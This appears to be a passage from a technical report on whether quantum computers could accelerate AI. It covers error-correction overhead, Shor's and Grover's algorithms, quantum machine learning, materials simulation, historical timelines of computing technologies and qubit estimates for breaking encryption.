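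A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so 50 qubits have about 10¹⁵. A single operation can change all of them, but measuring the qubits yields only one 50-bit string and destroys the rest of the information. If all the amplitudes are the same size, that string is random and useless. The popular claim that a quantum computer tries every answer at once leaves out this limit. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes for wrong answers cancel and those for right answers grow, and researchers know how to do this only for problems with a suitable structure.

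### Why quantum operations are slow

A good physical qubit has an error about once in 1,000 operations, while many useful algorithms need billions of operations. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so the computer can't protect its data with backup copies. The surface code, the best-understood method of error correction, instead spreads one logical qubit over a grid of physical ones. The machine repeatedly runs checks on groups of neighbouring qubits that reveal errors but not the stored information, and an ordinary computer works out which errors occurred. A typical grid for long calculations has about 1,800 physical qubits.

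Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated how much this slows a calculation. A round of checks takes about a microsecond with superconducting qubits. A Toffoli gate, the reversible gate introduced above, needs a specially purified quantum state that takes about 165 rounds to prepare, or roughly 170 microseconds. One cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor takes 0.33 nanoseconds, about 500,000 times less. If the qubits used are counted as well as the time, the gap between a Toffoli gate and a simple CMOS gate is about ten orders of magnitude.

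Future machines will be faster, but probably not by enough to close that gap. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) made optimistic assumptions about a quantum computer of the coming decades, giving it 10,000 logical qubits that could all operate at once, every 10 microseconds. It would perform about 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second, compared with 195 trillion for a chip like Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about one multiplication per parameter to produce one token. At those rates, the arithmetic would take the A100 less than a millisecond and the quantum computer 77 days.

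Running today's models on a quantum computer would therefore be pointless. Any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025).

### Shor's algorithm and Grover's algorithm

The most famous problem that quantum computers can solve in fewer operations is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating with a period of 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively.

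For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is extremely long, and no known classical method finds it quickly. Shor's algorithm puts all the exponents into superposition and calculates all the remainders together. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period. In the algorithm's standard form, doubling the length of the number multiplies the work by about eight. With the best known classical methods, the work grows faster than any fixed power of the length. The speedup is commonly called exponential, though *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the more careful word "superpolynomial". No one has proved that a fast classical method cannot exist, but decades of failure to find one are strong evidence that none does.

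Shor's algorithm threatens much of the encryption on the internet, but neither training nor running a neural network involves factoring large numbers.

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm applies to far more problems but gives a much smaller speedup. Suppose one entry in a list of a million is right, and the only way to recognise it is to test it. A classical computer needs 500,000 tests on average. Grover's algorithm starts with every entry at an amplitude of 1/1,000. Each round flips the sign of the right entry's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the right entry's amplitude by about 2/1,000. After 785 rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the right entry. The number of rounds for N entries is about 0.79 × √N, so the speedup is called quadratic.

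Many tasks in AI involve search, such as choosing among model designs or finding the best plan. But a quadratic speedup doesn't make an exponentially hard search easy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes on his blog that a classical brute-force search through strings of n bits takes on the order of 2ⁿ tests. Grover's algorithm takes about 2ⁿᐟ², so every two extra bits still double the work. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) notes that a quadratic improvement is known to be the best possible for this kind of quantum search. Because this limit is a mathematical theorem, even a superhuman AI could not beat it, and for a larger speedup it would have to look for problems with more structure to exploit.

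### When a quadratic speedup would pay off

Because quantum operations are slower, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup overtakes a classical one only on large problems. Suppose the quantum computer has to run some test M times, and the classical computer M² times. If one test takes a time t_Q on the quantum machine and t_C on the classical one, the quantum machine is faster when

M × t_Q < M² × t_C, or M > t_Q / t_C.

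At the break-even point, both machines take t_Q² / t_C.

Babbush and colleagues' example uses a very simple test with 100 Toffoli gates. At 170 microseconds per gate, the quantum computer takes 17 milliseconds to run the test. They assume that a classical processor core needs one cycle per Toffoli gate, or 33 nanoseconds for the whole test. The quantum computer is therefore slower per test by a factor of M = 515,000. The two would tie, after 2.4 hours, on a problem that requires 515,000 quantum tests or about 270 billion classical ones. On any smaller problem, the single core would finish first.

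A fairer comparison uses more than one core, since classical searches are usually easy to divide among many processors, and the error correction alone would probably keep thousands of them busy. With 3,000 cores, the break-even time increases 3,000-fold, to about ten months. Larger speedups change the picture completely. With a cubic speedup, the classical computer needs M³ tests, and with a quartic one M⁴. For the same simple test, Babbush and colleagues calculated these break-even times:

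| Speedup | Against one core | With classical work 1,000 times faster | With classical work a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

Break-even times are longer in more realistic tests. For simulated annealing, a standard optimization method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would need to run for 320 days to break even with a single classical core, and for 880 years to break even with 1,000-fold classical parallelism.

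Hoefler and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they compared a faster quantum computer with a single specialized chip. They calculated how much computation each test could involve if the quantum computer had to break even with the chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days. A quadratic speedup left time for at most 68 logical operations per test, or less than one 16-bit multiplication. Allowing one multiplication per test would push the break-even time to 58 days. A cubic speedup left time for 45,800 multiplications per test, but testing a neural network's answer would require running the network, which takes billions of multiplications.

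These estimates depend on the overhead of error correction, which researchers have made progress in reducing. If Toffoli gates became 100 times faster, the 880 years for simulated annealing would shrink to 32 days. *Magic state cultivation* (2024) described a way to prepare the special states these gates need with far fewer resources. However, Mehta, Menon and Zhou showed in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation* (2026) that earlier estimates of the method's overhead had relied on a noiseless final check that would destroy the state in a real computation. Without that check, each usable state takes more resources to prepare.

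Neutral-atom machines may need far fewer qubits, but they would be worse for quadratic speedups because they are slower. Cain and colleagues assume a millisecond per round of error checks, and in their simplest scheme a Toffoli gate takes about 96 rounds with their strongest code. At that speed, the break-even time rises from 2.4 hours to almost 90 years, because it grows with the square of the gate time.

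Later studies have mostly confirmed the original conclusion. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) applied Grover's algorithm to the search that Bitcoin miners perform and found that classical hardware is still faster and cheaper. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025), Babbush, King and colleagues still think that a practical advantage within the next two decades will probably require more than a quadratic speedup.

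The best case for quantum optimization comes from Omanakuttan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*. They studied the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy many conditions at once. At 179 variables, a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits would match 46 ordinary processor cores, with both taking about 15 hours. At 233 variables, it would be 100 times faster. The speedup is roughly quartic, because the best classical solver's time grows as 2^(0.176n) for n variables, while the quantum algorithm's grows as about 2^(0.044n) by the paper's formula. This estimate relies on an empirical formula for how the algorithm improves as its circuits get longer, not on a proof.

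### The case for quantum machine learning

Quantum computers seemed to offer machine learning much more than a quadratic speedup. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. Under the right conditions, its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, while a classical computer's grows at least in proportion to that number, since it has to write down the answer. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) recounts that many quantum machine learning algorithms followed, because linear algebra underlies most of machine learning.

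The trick is to store a list of numbers as amplitudes. Seventy billion numbers, as many as the parameters of a large language model, fit into the amplitudes of 37 qubits. In a 2015 essay called "Read the fine print", Aaronson pointed out that this speedup depends on three conditions: the data must get into the quantum computer quickly, the equations must be of a suitable kind, and the user must be content with limited information about the solution. If any of these conditions fails, the exponential advantage may disappear.

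Loading data into a quantum computer is a serious obstacle for AI, which uses enormous amounts of ordinary data. Even if loading each bit took only one operation, the future machine that Hoefler and colleagues consider could take in only 1 gigabit per second, a ten-thousandth of one GPU's rate. Loading 70 billion 16-bit parameters would take 19 minutes, and the machine would have to load them again whenever a measurement destroyed the quantum state.

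Many proposals assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM, which would deliver many stored numbers in superposition. But a reliable one would need a huge amount of control electronics. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) write in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the classical processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the original problem themselves.

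Getting results out is just as hard. A measurement of 37 qubits gives at most 37 bits. If a quantum computer calculated 70 billion new parameters, reading them out at 16 bits each would take at least 30 billion runs. This limit doesn't matter when the answer is a single number, such as an average, but training a neural network produces a full set of parameters.

Another difficulty is that there may be faster classical algorithms that no one has found yet. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash proposed a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems, which predict what someone will like from a table of other people's ratings. It was exponentially faster than any classical method then known. Two years later, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was only polynomially slower than the quantum one. The quantum algorithm relied on a special way of storing the table, and Tang realised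 that the same storage lets an ordinary computer work with a small random sample of entries, weighted towards the most informative ones.

Researchers have since "dequantized" several other algorithms in this way. Tang's approach works when a few underlying patterns explain most of the table, as with people's tastes in films. It doesn't remove the 2009 algorithm's advantage for every system of equations.

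Because of these problems, many researchers turned to quantum neural networks, which are circuits with adjustable settings that a classical computer tunes step by step. These can be very hard to train because, in many of them, the effect of changing a setting shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem known as a barren plateau. If each added qubit halves the effect, detecting it takes four times as many measurements, so ten more qubits would require about a million times as many. Circuits can be designed to avoid the problem, but *Matched but Not Better* (2026) notes that a classical computer can simulate many of those once it has collected data from the quantum device. In the paper's tests on six clinical datasets, the quantum models matched classical ones but did not beat them.

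### Where quantum learning has a proven advantage

The loading problem disappears when the data are already quantum. In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments than any method that measures each sample separately. The computer stores quantum states from several experiments and measures them jointly, which reveals relations between them that separate measurements mostly destroy. The team demonstrated the effect on a Google processor using up to 40 qubits. But *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) expresses doubt that such advantages will carry over to generating language or recognising images, which use classical data.

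Huang and others have since made claims closer to ordinary AI. In 2025 he and colleagues at Google described quantum generative models that avoid barren plateaus and can produce data patterns that classical computers could not. They tested the models on a 68-qubit processor. But these patterns come from quantum circuits, and nobody has shown that text or images contain patterns of this kind.

In a 2026 paper, Zhao, Huang and colleagues present quantum oracle sketching, a method that lets a quantum computer use classical data without storing it. As each item arrives, such as one entry from a large table, the computer slightly rotates the amplitude that corresponds to the item's position, then discards the item. After enough items, the rotations add up to approximately the operation that a QRAM would have provided. The number of items needed grows with the square of the number of times the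 algorithm consults the data, which Zhao and colleagues prove is the best possible rate.

A tiny quantum computer can provably solve linear equations, sort items into two classes and find the main patterns in data with exponentially less memory than a classical machine would need. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about how hard a mathematical problem is. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers.

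The advantage is in memory, though, and memory is cheap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough room for the data may be faster in practice. A trillion 16-bit numbers fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte disk. A quantum computer would have to process at least a trillion items to get the same information. Even on the optimistic assumption that each item needs only one Toffoli gate, this would take more than five years at 170 microseconds per gate. Many of the rotations can be done in any order, so a larger machine might save time by doing them in parallel. The method could be useful where data arrive too fast to store, as in particle colliders, provided the quantum computer could keep up.

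Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, explains that the method needs a quantum state that survives while the whole data stream passes through, and a machine that accepts new data during a calculation. Today's quantum computing services mostly run circuits prepared in advance, so Markidis prepared the circuits on a classical computer and used them to match DNA sequences. The matching worked with relatively few samples, but the circuits were too long for present devices, and preparing them in advance gives up the method's proven memory advantage.

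The proven advantages, which depend on having the right hardware, are for fairly simple methods of data analysis. No one has proved a comparable advantage for training a large language model. Huang told Quanta Magazine that he would try to speed up machine learning once he had a working quantum computer and had tested it with Shor's algorithm (*New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever*).

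### Simulating materials for better chips

Quantum computers may do more for AI indirectly, by helping to find better materials for conventional hardware. Electrons in a material obey quantum mechanics, and an exact description of their interactions can take exponentially many numbers. A quantum computer can represent the electrons with qubits that evolve by the same rules. This also avoids the problems of loading and reading data, because the description of a molecule is short and the answer may be one number, such as its energy. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications of quantum computers.

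Quantum computers could simulate some quantum systems far faster than classical computers. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that a machine with 370,000 physical qubits could simulate a chain of 100 interacting quantum particles in about two hours, while a leading classical method would take about 100 years. However, the chain is a theoretical model rather than a real transistor material. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) states that practical problems in chemistry and materials science need 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations. If each operation took 170 microseconds and they ran one after another, a billion would take about two days and a trillion would take more than five years.

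Quantum computers would also have to compete with strong classical methods. Approximations such as density functional theory already handle many common materials well, so quantum computers would help mainly where electrons influence one another strongly. Ralli, Weaving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* that classical algorithms can often exploit the same structure that quantum algorithms do. They add that nobody knows how much chemists would gain from very large exact calculations, because no one has been able to do them. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes how a simulation of a magnetic material on a noisy quantum processor beat brute-force classical methods, but researchers then reproduced its results with cleverer classical methods.

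Even quantum computers probably can't efficiently find the lowest-energy state of every system. But real materials often settle instead into a state that is only lower in energy than its neighbours. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes a proof that quantum computers can find such states efficiently and that classical computers cannot if, as most experts believe, quantum computers are fundamentally more powerful.

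For AI hardware, quantum simulation might help find better metal contacts for two-dimensional transistors, or superconductors that need less cooling. Google's researchers have worked out in detail how it could help with fusion energy, batteries and drug discovery. But Babbush and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, no quantum computer had shown a conclusive advantage on any problem of real-world consequence. Even a successful simulation would yield only a concept, which would still have to be turned into a working device.

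AI could also reduce the need for quantum computers. If a classical model trained on a few hundred quantum simulations could predict the properties of other materials, chip researchers would need the quantum computer only to produce the training data. Babbush and colleagues see this as a reason to look for problems on which classical machine learning generalises poorly, because quantum computers would remain useful for those.

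## How long earlier computing technologies took from idea to mass use

Several alternatives to today's chips have existed as laboratory devices for years. Earlier inventions give some idea of how long it can take to go from the laboratory to mass production. The table lists four that reached mass production, along with quantum computing, which has not.

| Technology | Concept | Working device | Mass-produced part | Concept to mass production |
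|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 | 1960 | Mid-1960s | About 40 years |
| Integrated circuit | 1952 | 1958 | Early 1960s | About 10 years |
| FinFET | 1984 | 1989 | 2012 | 28 years |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | About 1984 | 1986 | 2019 | About 35 years |
| Quantum computer | 1980 | 1995 | Not yet | 46 years so far |

The integrated circuit was the quickest because most of what it needed already existed. Geoffrey Dummer, a British radar engineer, suggested in 1952 that a solid block of material could contain a whole circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one in 1958 from a sliver of germanium, with wires attached by hand. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out how to lay the wiring on the chip, using a process his colleague Jean Hoerni had just developed for making transistors. Early chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced,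 but the US Air Force wanted them for missiles and NASA wanted them for the Apollo spacecraft. The average price in the United States fell from about $50 in 1962 to just over $2 in 1968, and by then most buyers were civilian.

The FinFET was invented long before chipmakers needed it. It is a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin, so the gate, the electrode that switches it, can wrap around three sides and shut off the current more completely. Two Japanese researchers calculated in 1984 how a transistor with gates on two sides would behave, and a team at Hitachi built a fin-shaped one in 1989. But flat transistors still worked well then, and they improved each time they shrank. In the late 1990s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the fin design with US military research money, expecting that flat transistors would eventually leak too much current. Flat transistors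 reached that point at about 20 nanometres, and Intel began selling chips with FinFETs in 2012.

### The field-effect transistor

Lilienfeld's patent describes a thin film of semiconductor with a metal electrode next to it. A voltage on the electrode attracts or repels charge in the film, which changes how well the film conducts. Almost every transistor in use today works this way. Lilienfeld published no measurements of a working device, and he probably couldn't have made one work with the materials of the 1920s.

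William Shockley of Bell Labs tried the same idea in 1945 with a film of silicon and saw almost no effect. A year later his colleague John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface were shielding the interior from the electrode. While investigating these surfaces, Bardeen and Walter Brattain came upon the transistor in December 1947. It worked on a different principle, injecting charge into a piece of germanium through two closely spaced metal contacts.

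Useful transistors also required much purer materials, because a few foreign atoms per billion can change how a semiconductor conducts. Around 1950, William Pfann, also at Bell Labs, developed zone refining, in which a heater melts a narrow band of a germanium bar and moves slowly along it. Most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid than in the solid, so they travel with the molten band to the end of the bar. Repeated passes left about one impurity atom in ten billion.

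Electrons trapped at the surface still hindered the field-effect transistor. In 1955, Carl Frosch of Bell Labs accidentally let water vapour into a hot furnace and found that the silicon inside had grown a smooth layer of oxide. Mohamed Atalla's group then showed that a carefully grown oxide removes most of the surface traps. Atalla and Dawon Kahng used such a layer as the insulator in a working field-effect transistor, which Bell Labs presented in 1960, 35 years after Lilienfeld's patent.

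Bell Labs did little with the MOS transistor because it was slower than other transistors already on sale. The companies that took it up found that its switching voltage drifted in use. Engineers eventually traced the drift to sodium, a common contaminant that got onto the chips from furnaces and human skin and moved through the oxide when a voltage was applied. The first commercial devices appeared in 1964, and calculators and memory chips created a large market around 1970.

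The delay had several causes. For two decades hardly anyone tried to build the device. After an experiment at Bell Labs failed, Bardeen took about a year to explain why. Getting a clean enough surface took another 14 years, and making the device reliable and finding customers took most of the 1960s.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it prints finer details than the 193-nanometre light that the most advanced chip factories used before it. In the mid-1980s, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT began using similar radiation to project patterns. He presented his first images in 1986 and later recalled that the audience did not believe him.

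EUV light is hard to work with because almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The machine therefore has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and still reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, about 2% of the light remains (0.7¹¹).

An EUV machine has to print over 100 wafers an hour to pay for itself, so its light source has to be very powerful. The successful design fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A weak pulse flattens each droplet, and a strong one turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Sources delivered about 10 watts around 2011, while economic production needed about 250. In 2017, ASML announced that it had reached 250 watts, and Samsung and TSMC began mass production with EUV over the next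 two years.

The plan in the late 1990s was to use EUV in production by about 2005, but it slipped by well over a decade despite billions of dollars of spending. Money was sometimes the constraint. When the US government cut its funding for EUV in 1996, Intel and other chipmakers set up a consortium to keep the work going at the national laboratories. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and agreed to pay for part of its research. Progress also took time because, although everyone involved knew the light source had to be brighter, they had to build, run and repair each machine before designing the next.

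### Rivals that silicon overtook

A list of successes makes new technologies look more likely to succeed than they are. Josephson junctions, the superconducting switches described above, can switch in around ten picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In the late 1960s, IBM began working on a computer made of them. Its junctions, made of lead alloys, tended to fail after repeated cooling and warming, and fast superconducting memory proved difficult to build. IBM gave up in 1983, when it judged that silicon had improved so much that the finished machine would not be fast enough to have a worthwhile lead. That same year, researchers at Bell Labs described a much sturdier junction made of niobium.

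Gallium arsenide seemed less risky, since it is an ordinary semiconductor in which electrons move several times more easily than in silicon. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it for his Cray-3. But gallium arsenide doesn't grow a good insulating oxide, as silicon does, so engineers could not use it to make the dense, low-power circuits that were making silicon chips cheap. The wafers were also small and brittle. Cray's company installed a single Cray-3 in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995, as buyers turned to machines that combined many inexpensive silicon processors.

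Bubble memory and 3D XPoint were attempts to replace existing memory rather than processors. Bell Labs invented bubble memory in the late 1960s. It stored bits as tiny magnetised spots that moved through a thin film, kept its data without power and had no moving parts. Texas Instruments started selling it in 1977. But hard disks soon became much cheaper and silicon memory was faster, so most manufacturers left the market within about five years.

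A computing part can reach mass production and still fail, as 3D XPoint memory did. Intel and Micron announced it in 2015 as up to 1,000 times faster than flash, the silicon memory in phones and solid-state drives. The products went on sale in 2017. They were faster than flash and cheaper than a computer's main memory, but few customers needed something in between. Meanwhile, flash makers kept lowering their costs by stacking more layers of cells. Micron pulled out in 2021 and Intel in 2022.

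In each case, the rival had to beat the silicon of the year in which it would be ready, not of the year in which the project began. Suppose a new device starts with an advantage of *A* over silicon, and silicon doubles its performance per dollar every *D* years. If the new device does not improve during development, its lead disappears after

D × log₂ A

years. With a doubling time of two years, a tenfold lead lasts 6.6 years and a hundredfold lead 13. Silicon could also pay for its own improvement, because each generation of chips earned the money to develop the next, while a rival depended on investors' patience.

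A new substrate would now compete with silicon that is improving more slowly. The clock speeds of silicon processors have risen little since about 2005, and transistors are approaching their minimum size. If silicon's performance per dollar doubled only every four years, a tenfold lead would last 13 years, compared with 6.6 years if it doubled every two. Some technologies that failed to replace silicon also found other uses. Gallium arsenide amplifies radio signals in mobile phones, and Josephson junctions are the main component of the superconducting qubits that Google and IBM make.

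### From quantum theory to the first qubits

In 1980, Paul Benioff, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, showed that a system obeying quantum mechanics could carry out the steps of an ordinary computation without losing energy. He was building on Bennett's work on reversible computing and did not claim that such a machine would be faster. In a 1981 lecture, Richard Feynman proposed using quantum computers to simulate other quantum systems. In 1985, David Deutsch of Oxford described a universal quantum computer, which could run any quantum program, and gave a small, artificial example of a problem it could solve in fewer steps than an ordinary computer.

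For the next nine years, the only known practical use for such a machine was simulating physics. Shor's algorithm added a second use, factoring, in 1994, but many physicists still doubted that anyone could build the hardware, because qubits are so prone to error. Landauer, whose limit on erasing bits appears above, was among the most persistent sceptics and suggested that papers on quantum computing carry a warning that the scheme would probably not work.

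Shor showed how to correct the errors in 1995, with a code that spreads one qubit over nine, and Andrew Steane at Oxford published a seven-qubit code the following year. Cain and colleagues date the theoretical case for large quantum computers to this work of 1995 and 1996, which showed that a computation can be made reliable if the error rate of the physical parts is below some threshold. The theory took about 16 years to develop, with few people working on it and almost no equipment.

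The first quantum computing devices came at about the same time. In 1995, Christopher Monroe, David Wineland and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology performed a two-qubit operation on a single trapped beryllium ion, with one qubit in its internal state and the other in its motion. In 1999, researchers at the Japanese company NEC made the first superconducting qubit, which kept its quantum state for only a few nanoseconds. A team led by Isaac Chuang at IBM factored 15 in 2001 with seven qubits, each the nucleus of an atom in a specially made molecule. That method could not be extended to many more qubits because the signal weakens as the molecule gets larger.

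From then on, progress depended mainly on experiments. Superconducting qubits now keep their state for tens of microseconds or more, over 10,000 times longer than NEC's did. Physicists achieved this by redesigning the circuits, finding better materials and tracking down many small sources of noise. The first digital quantum circuits in neutral atoms, another leading substrate, date only from 2022. Okdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* mentions that NEC, despite its early start, recently gave up its quantum computer, which had reached just eight qubits after 27 years.

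### Error correction that works

A code only helps if its extra qubits remove more errors than they add. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the standard formula. If *p* is the error rate of the physical parts and *p*ₜₕ the threshold, the error rate of the logical qubit is proportional to

(p / pₜₕ)^((d + 1) / 2),

where *d* is the distance of the code. A code with distance 3 can correct any single error, one with distance 5 any two, and one with distance 7 any three. Below the threshold, p / pₜₕ is less than 1, so each step up in distance divides the logical error rate by the same factor, pₜₕ / p. Above the threshold, each step makes matters worse.

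In 2024, 28 years after Steane's code, Google gave the first clear demonstration that a larger error-correcting code can lower the error rate. It used Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. Raising the code's distance from 3 to 5, and then to 7, roughly halved the error rate each time, leaving about 1.4 errors per 1,000 rounds of error checks at distance 7.

Lavasani and colleagues then did much better with Helios, a Quantinuum machine that uses trapped barium ions as qubits. Each step in distance divided the error rate by about 12. At distance 7, which took 73 ions, a stored logical qubit had about five errors per million rounds. If Willow's errors kept falling at the rate Google measured, it would need a grid of about 1,000 qubits to match that. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports the Helios figure as a record.

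The record is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be half as high or almost twice as high. The record is also for a qubit in storage. Quantinuum tested computation with only a limited set of operations, at distances 3 and 5. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only from those operations. The Toffoli gates in Shor's algorithm also need the specially purified states described earlier, which this experiment did not produce.

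### How many qubits it takes to break encryption

As quantum hardware improved, theorists found ways to do the same computations with fewer qubits. According to Quanta Magazine, physicists once thought that running Shor's algorithm against real encryption would take billions of qubits. The main benchmark is RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects cryptocurrencies, uses shorter keys and is easier for a quantum computer to break.

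| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 | 3.1 days |

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with one error per 1,000 operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) made the same assumptions, so the 20-fold fall in the number of qubits needed came entirely from better methods. In 2024, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed that a quantum computer could do arithmetic with a 2,048-bit number using fewer than 2,048 logical qubits, which researchers had widely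 assumed was impossible. Their method works with the remainders left after division by many small primes, and approximates the final result instead of storing all of it. It needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with about 3 billion for the 2019 method. Gidney cut the 2 trillion more than 100-fold and further reduced the number of qubits by packing idle ones more tightly.

Much of the saving in qubits came from a longer run. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's design uses 897,864 qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). Running them for a full week would take 151 million qubit-hours. But the number of qubits matters more than this comparison suggests, because a smaller machine could exist sooner and someone trying to break an old secret can usually wait a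 week.

Google's estimate of the total effort needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography is also lower than earlier ones. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of gates is about a tenth of the best previous figure. One version of their attack uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and would run in 23 minutes. They withheld the circuits for security reasons but published a mathematical proof that they have them.

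The lowest figure in the table depends on hardware that does not exist yet. It comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, who work for the French company Alice & Bob. The company makes a kind of superconducting qubit designed to almost never flip between 0 and 1, which leaves only one other type of error to correct. But the estimate assumes that an accidental flip happens about once a century, far longer than anyone has measured. With one flip an hour and an extra layer of protection, the number of qubits would double to about 45,000. Cain and colleagues' slower neutral-atom design would need fewer than that.

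### Quantum machines in late 2026

The largest machines that can compute with their qubits are still far smaller than any of these designs. Helios has 98 qubits, and its predecessor H2-1 has 56, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). IBM's current processor, Nighthawk r2, has 120. IBM (2026) announced in November that it would build a successor. According to IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026), the new chip should have 520 usable qubits, and IBM plans to link two of them in 2027 for a total of 1,040.

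Neutral-atom machines are larger. Cain and colleagues cite error-corrected computation on about 500 atoms, and a separate experiment trapped 6,100 without computing with them. *Towards Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Error Correction with Reconfigurable Atom Arrays* (Zhao, Duckering and colleagues, 2026) puts today's experimental systems at around 1,000 qubits. The number of qubits alone can mislead, though. IBM made a superconducting chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023, then concentrated on smaller chips with fewer errors.

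Counts of logical qubits are even harder to compare. Quantum Computing Report describes 12 logical qubits at the American company Infleqtion, which aims for more than 1,000 by 2030. In September 2026 Infleqtion reached 30, using 80 atoms. But Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the company's code has distance 2, so it can detect an error but not correct it. When it detects one, the computer has to discard the run and start again. That works for short calculations, but in one with millions of steps almost every run would be discarded.

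Okdiario reports that IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations", a term that IBM and its partners don't define precisely. The US Department of Energy is offering up to $215 million in a competition to reach 100 logical qubits and 100,000 such operations by the end of 2028. If a hard operation is roughly comparable to a Toffoli gate, Google's attack on elliptic-curve cryptography would need 900 times as many operations as the competition's target.

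The required error rate is also much lower than anyone has achieved. A 23-minute run has about 1.4 billion rounds of one microsecond each, so 1,200 logical qubits would have 1.7 trillion opportunities to fail. The error rate per logical qubit per round must therefore be well under one in a trillion. If each step in code distance kept dividing the errors on Helios by 12, seven more steps would be enough, and each logical qubit would need about 660 ions. All 1,200 would need about 800,000 ions, 8,000 times as many as Helios has. Denser codes could reduce that number, but ion traps and neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than superconducting chips, as Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues note.

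### Does the long-run trend depend on the substrate?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that problems with individual technologies hardly matter in the long run. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy through the twentieth century. The points span five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and lie close to a smooth, accelerating curve. Kurzweil concludes that whenever one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to follow the flat silicon chip.

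In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. He found that progress was slow until around the Second World War, then abruptly became very fast.

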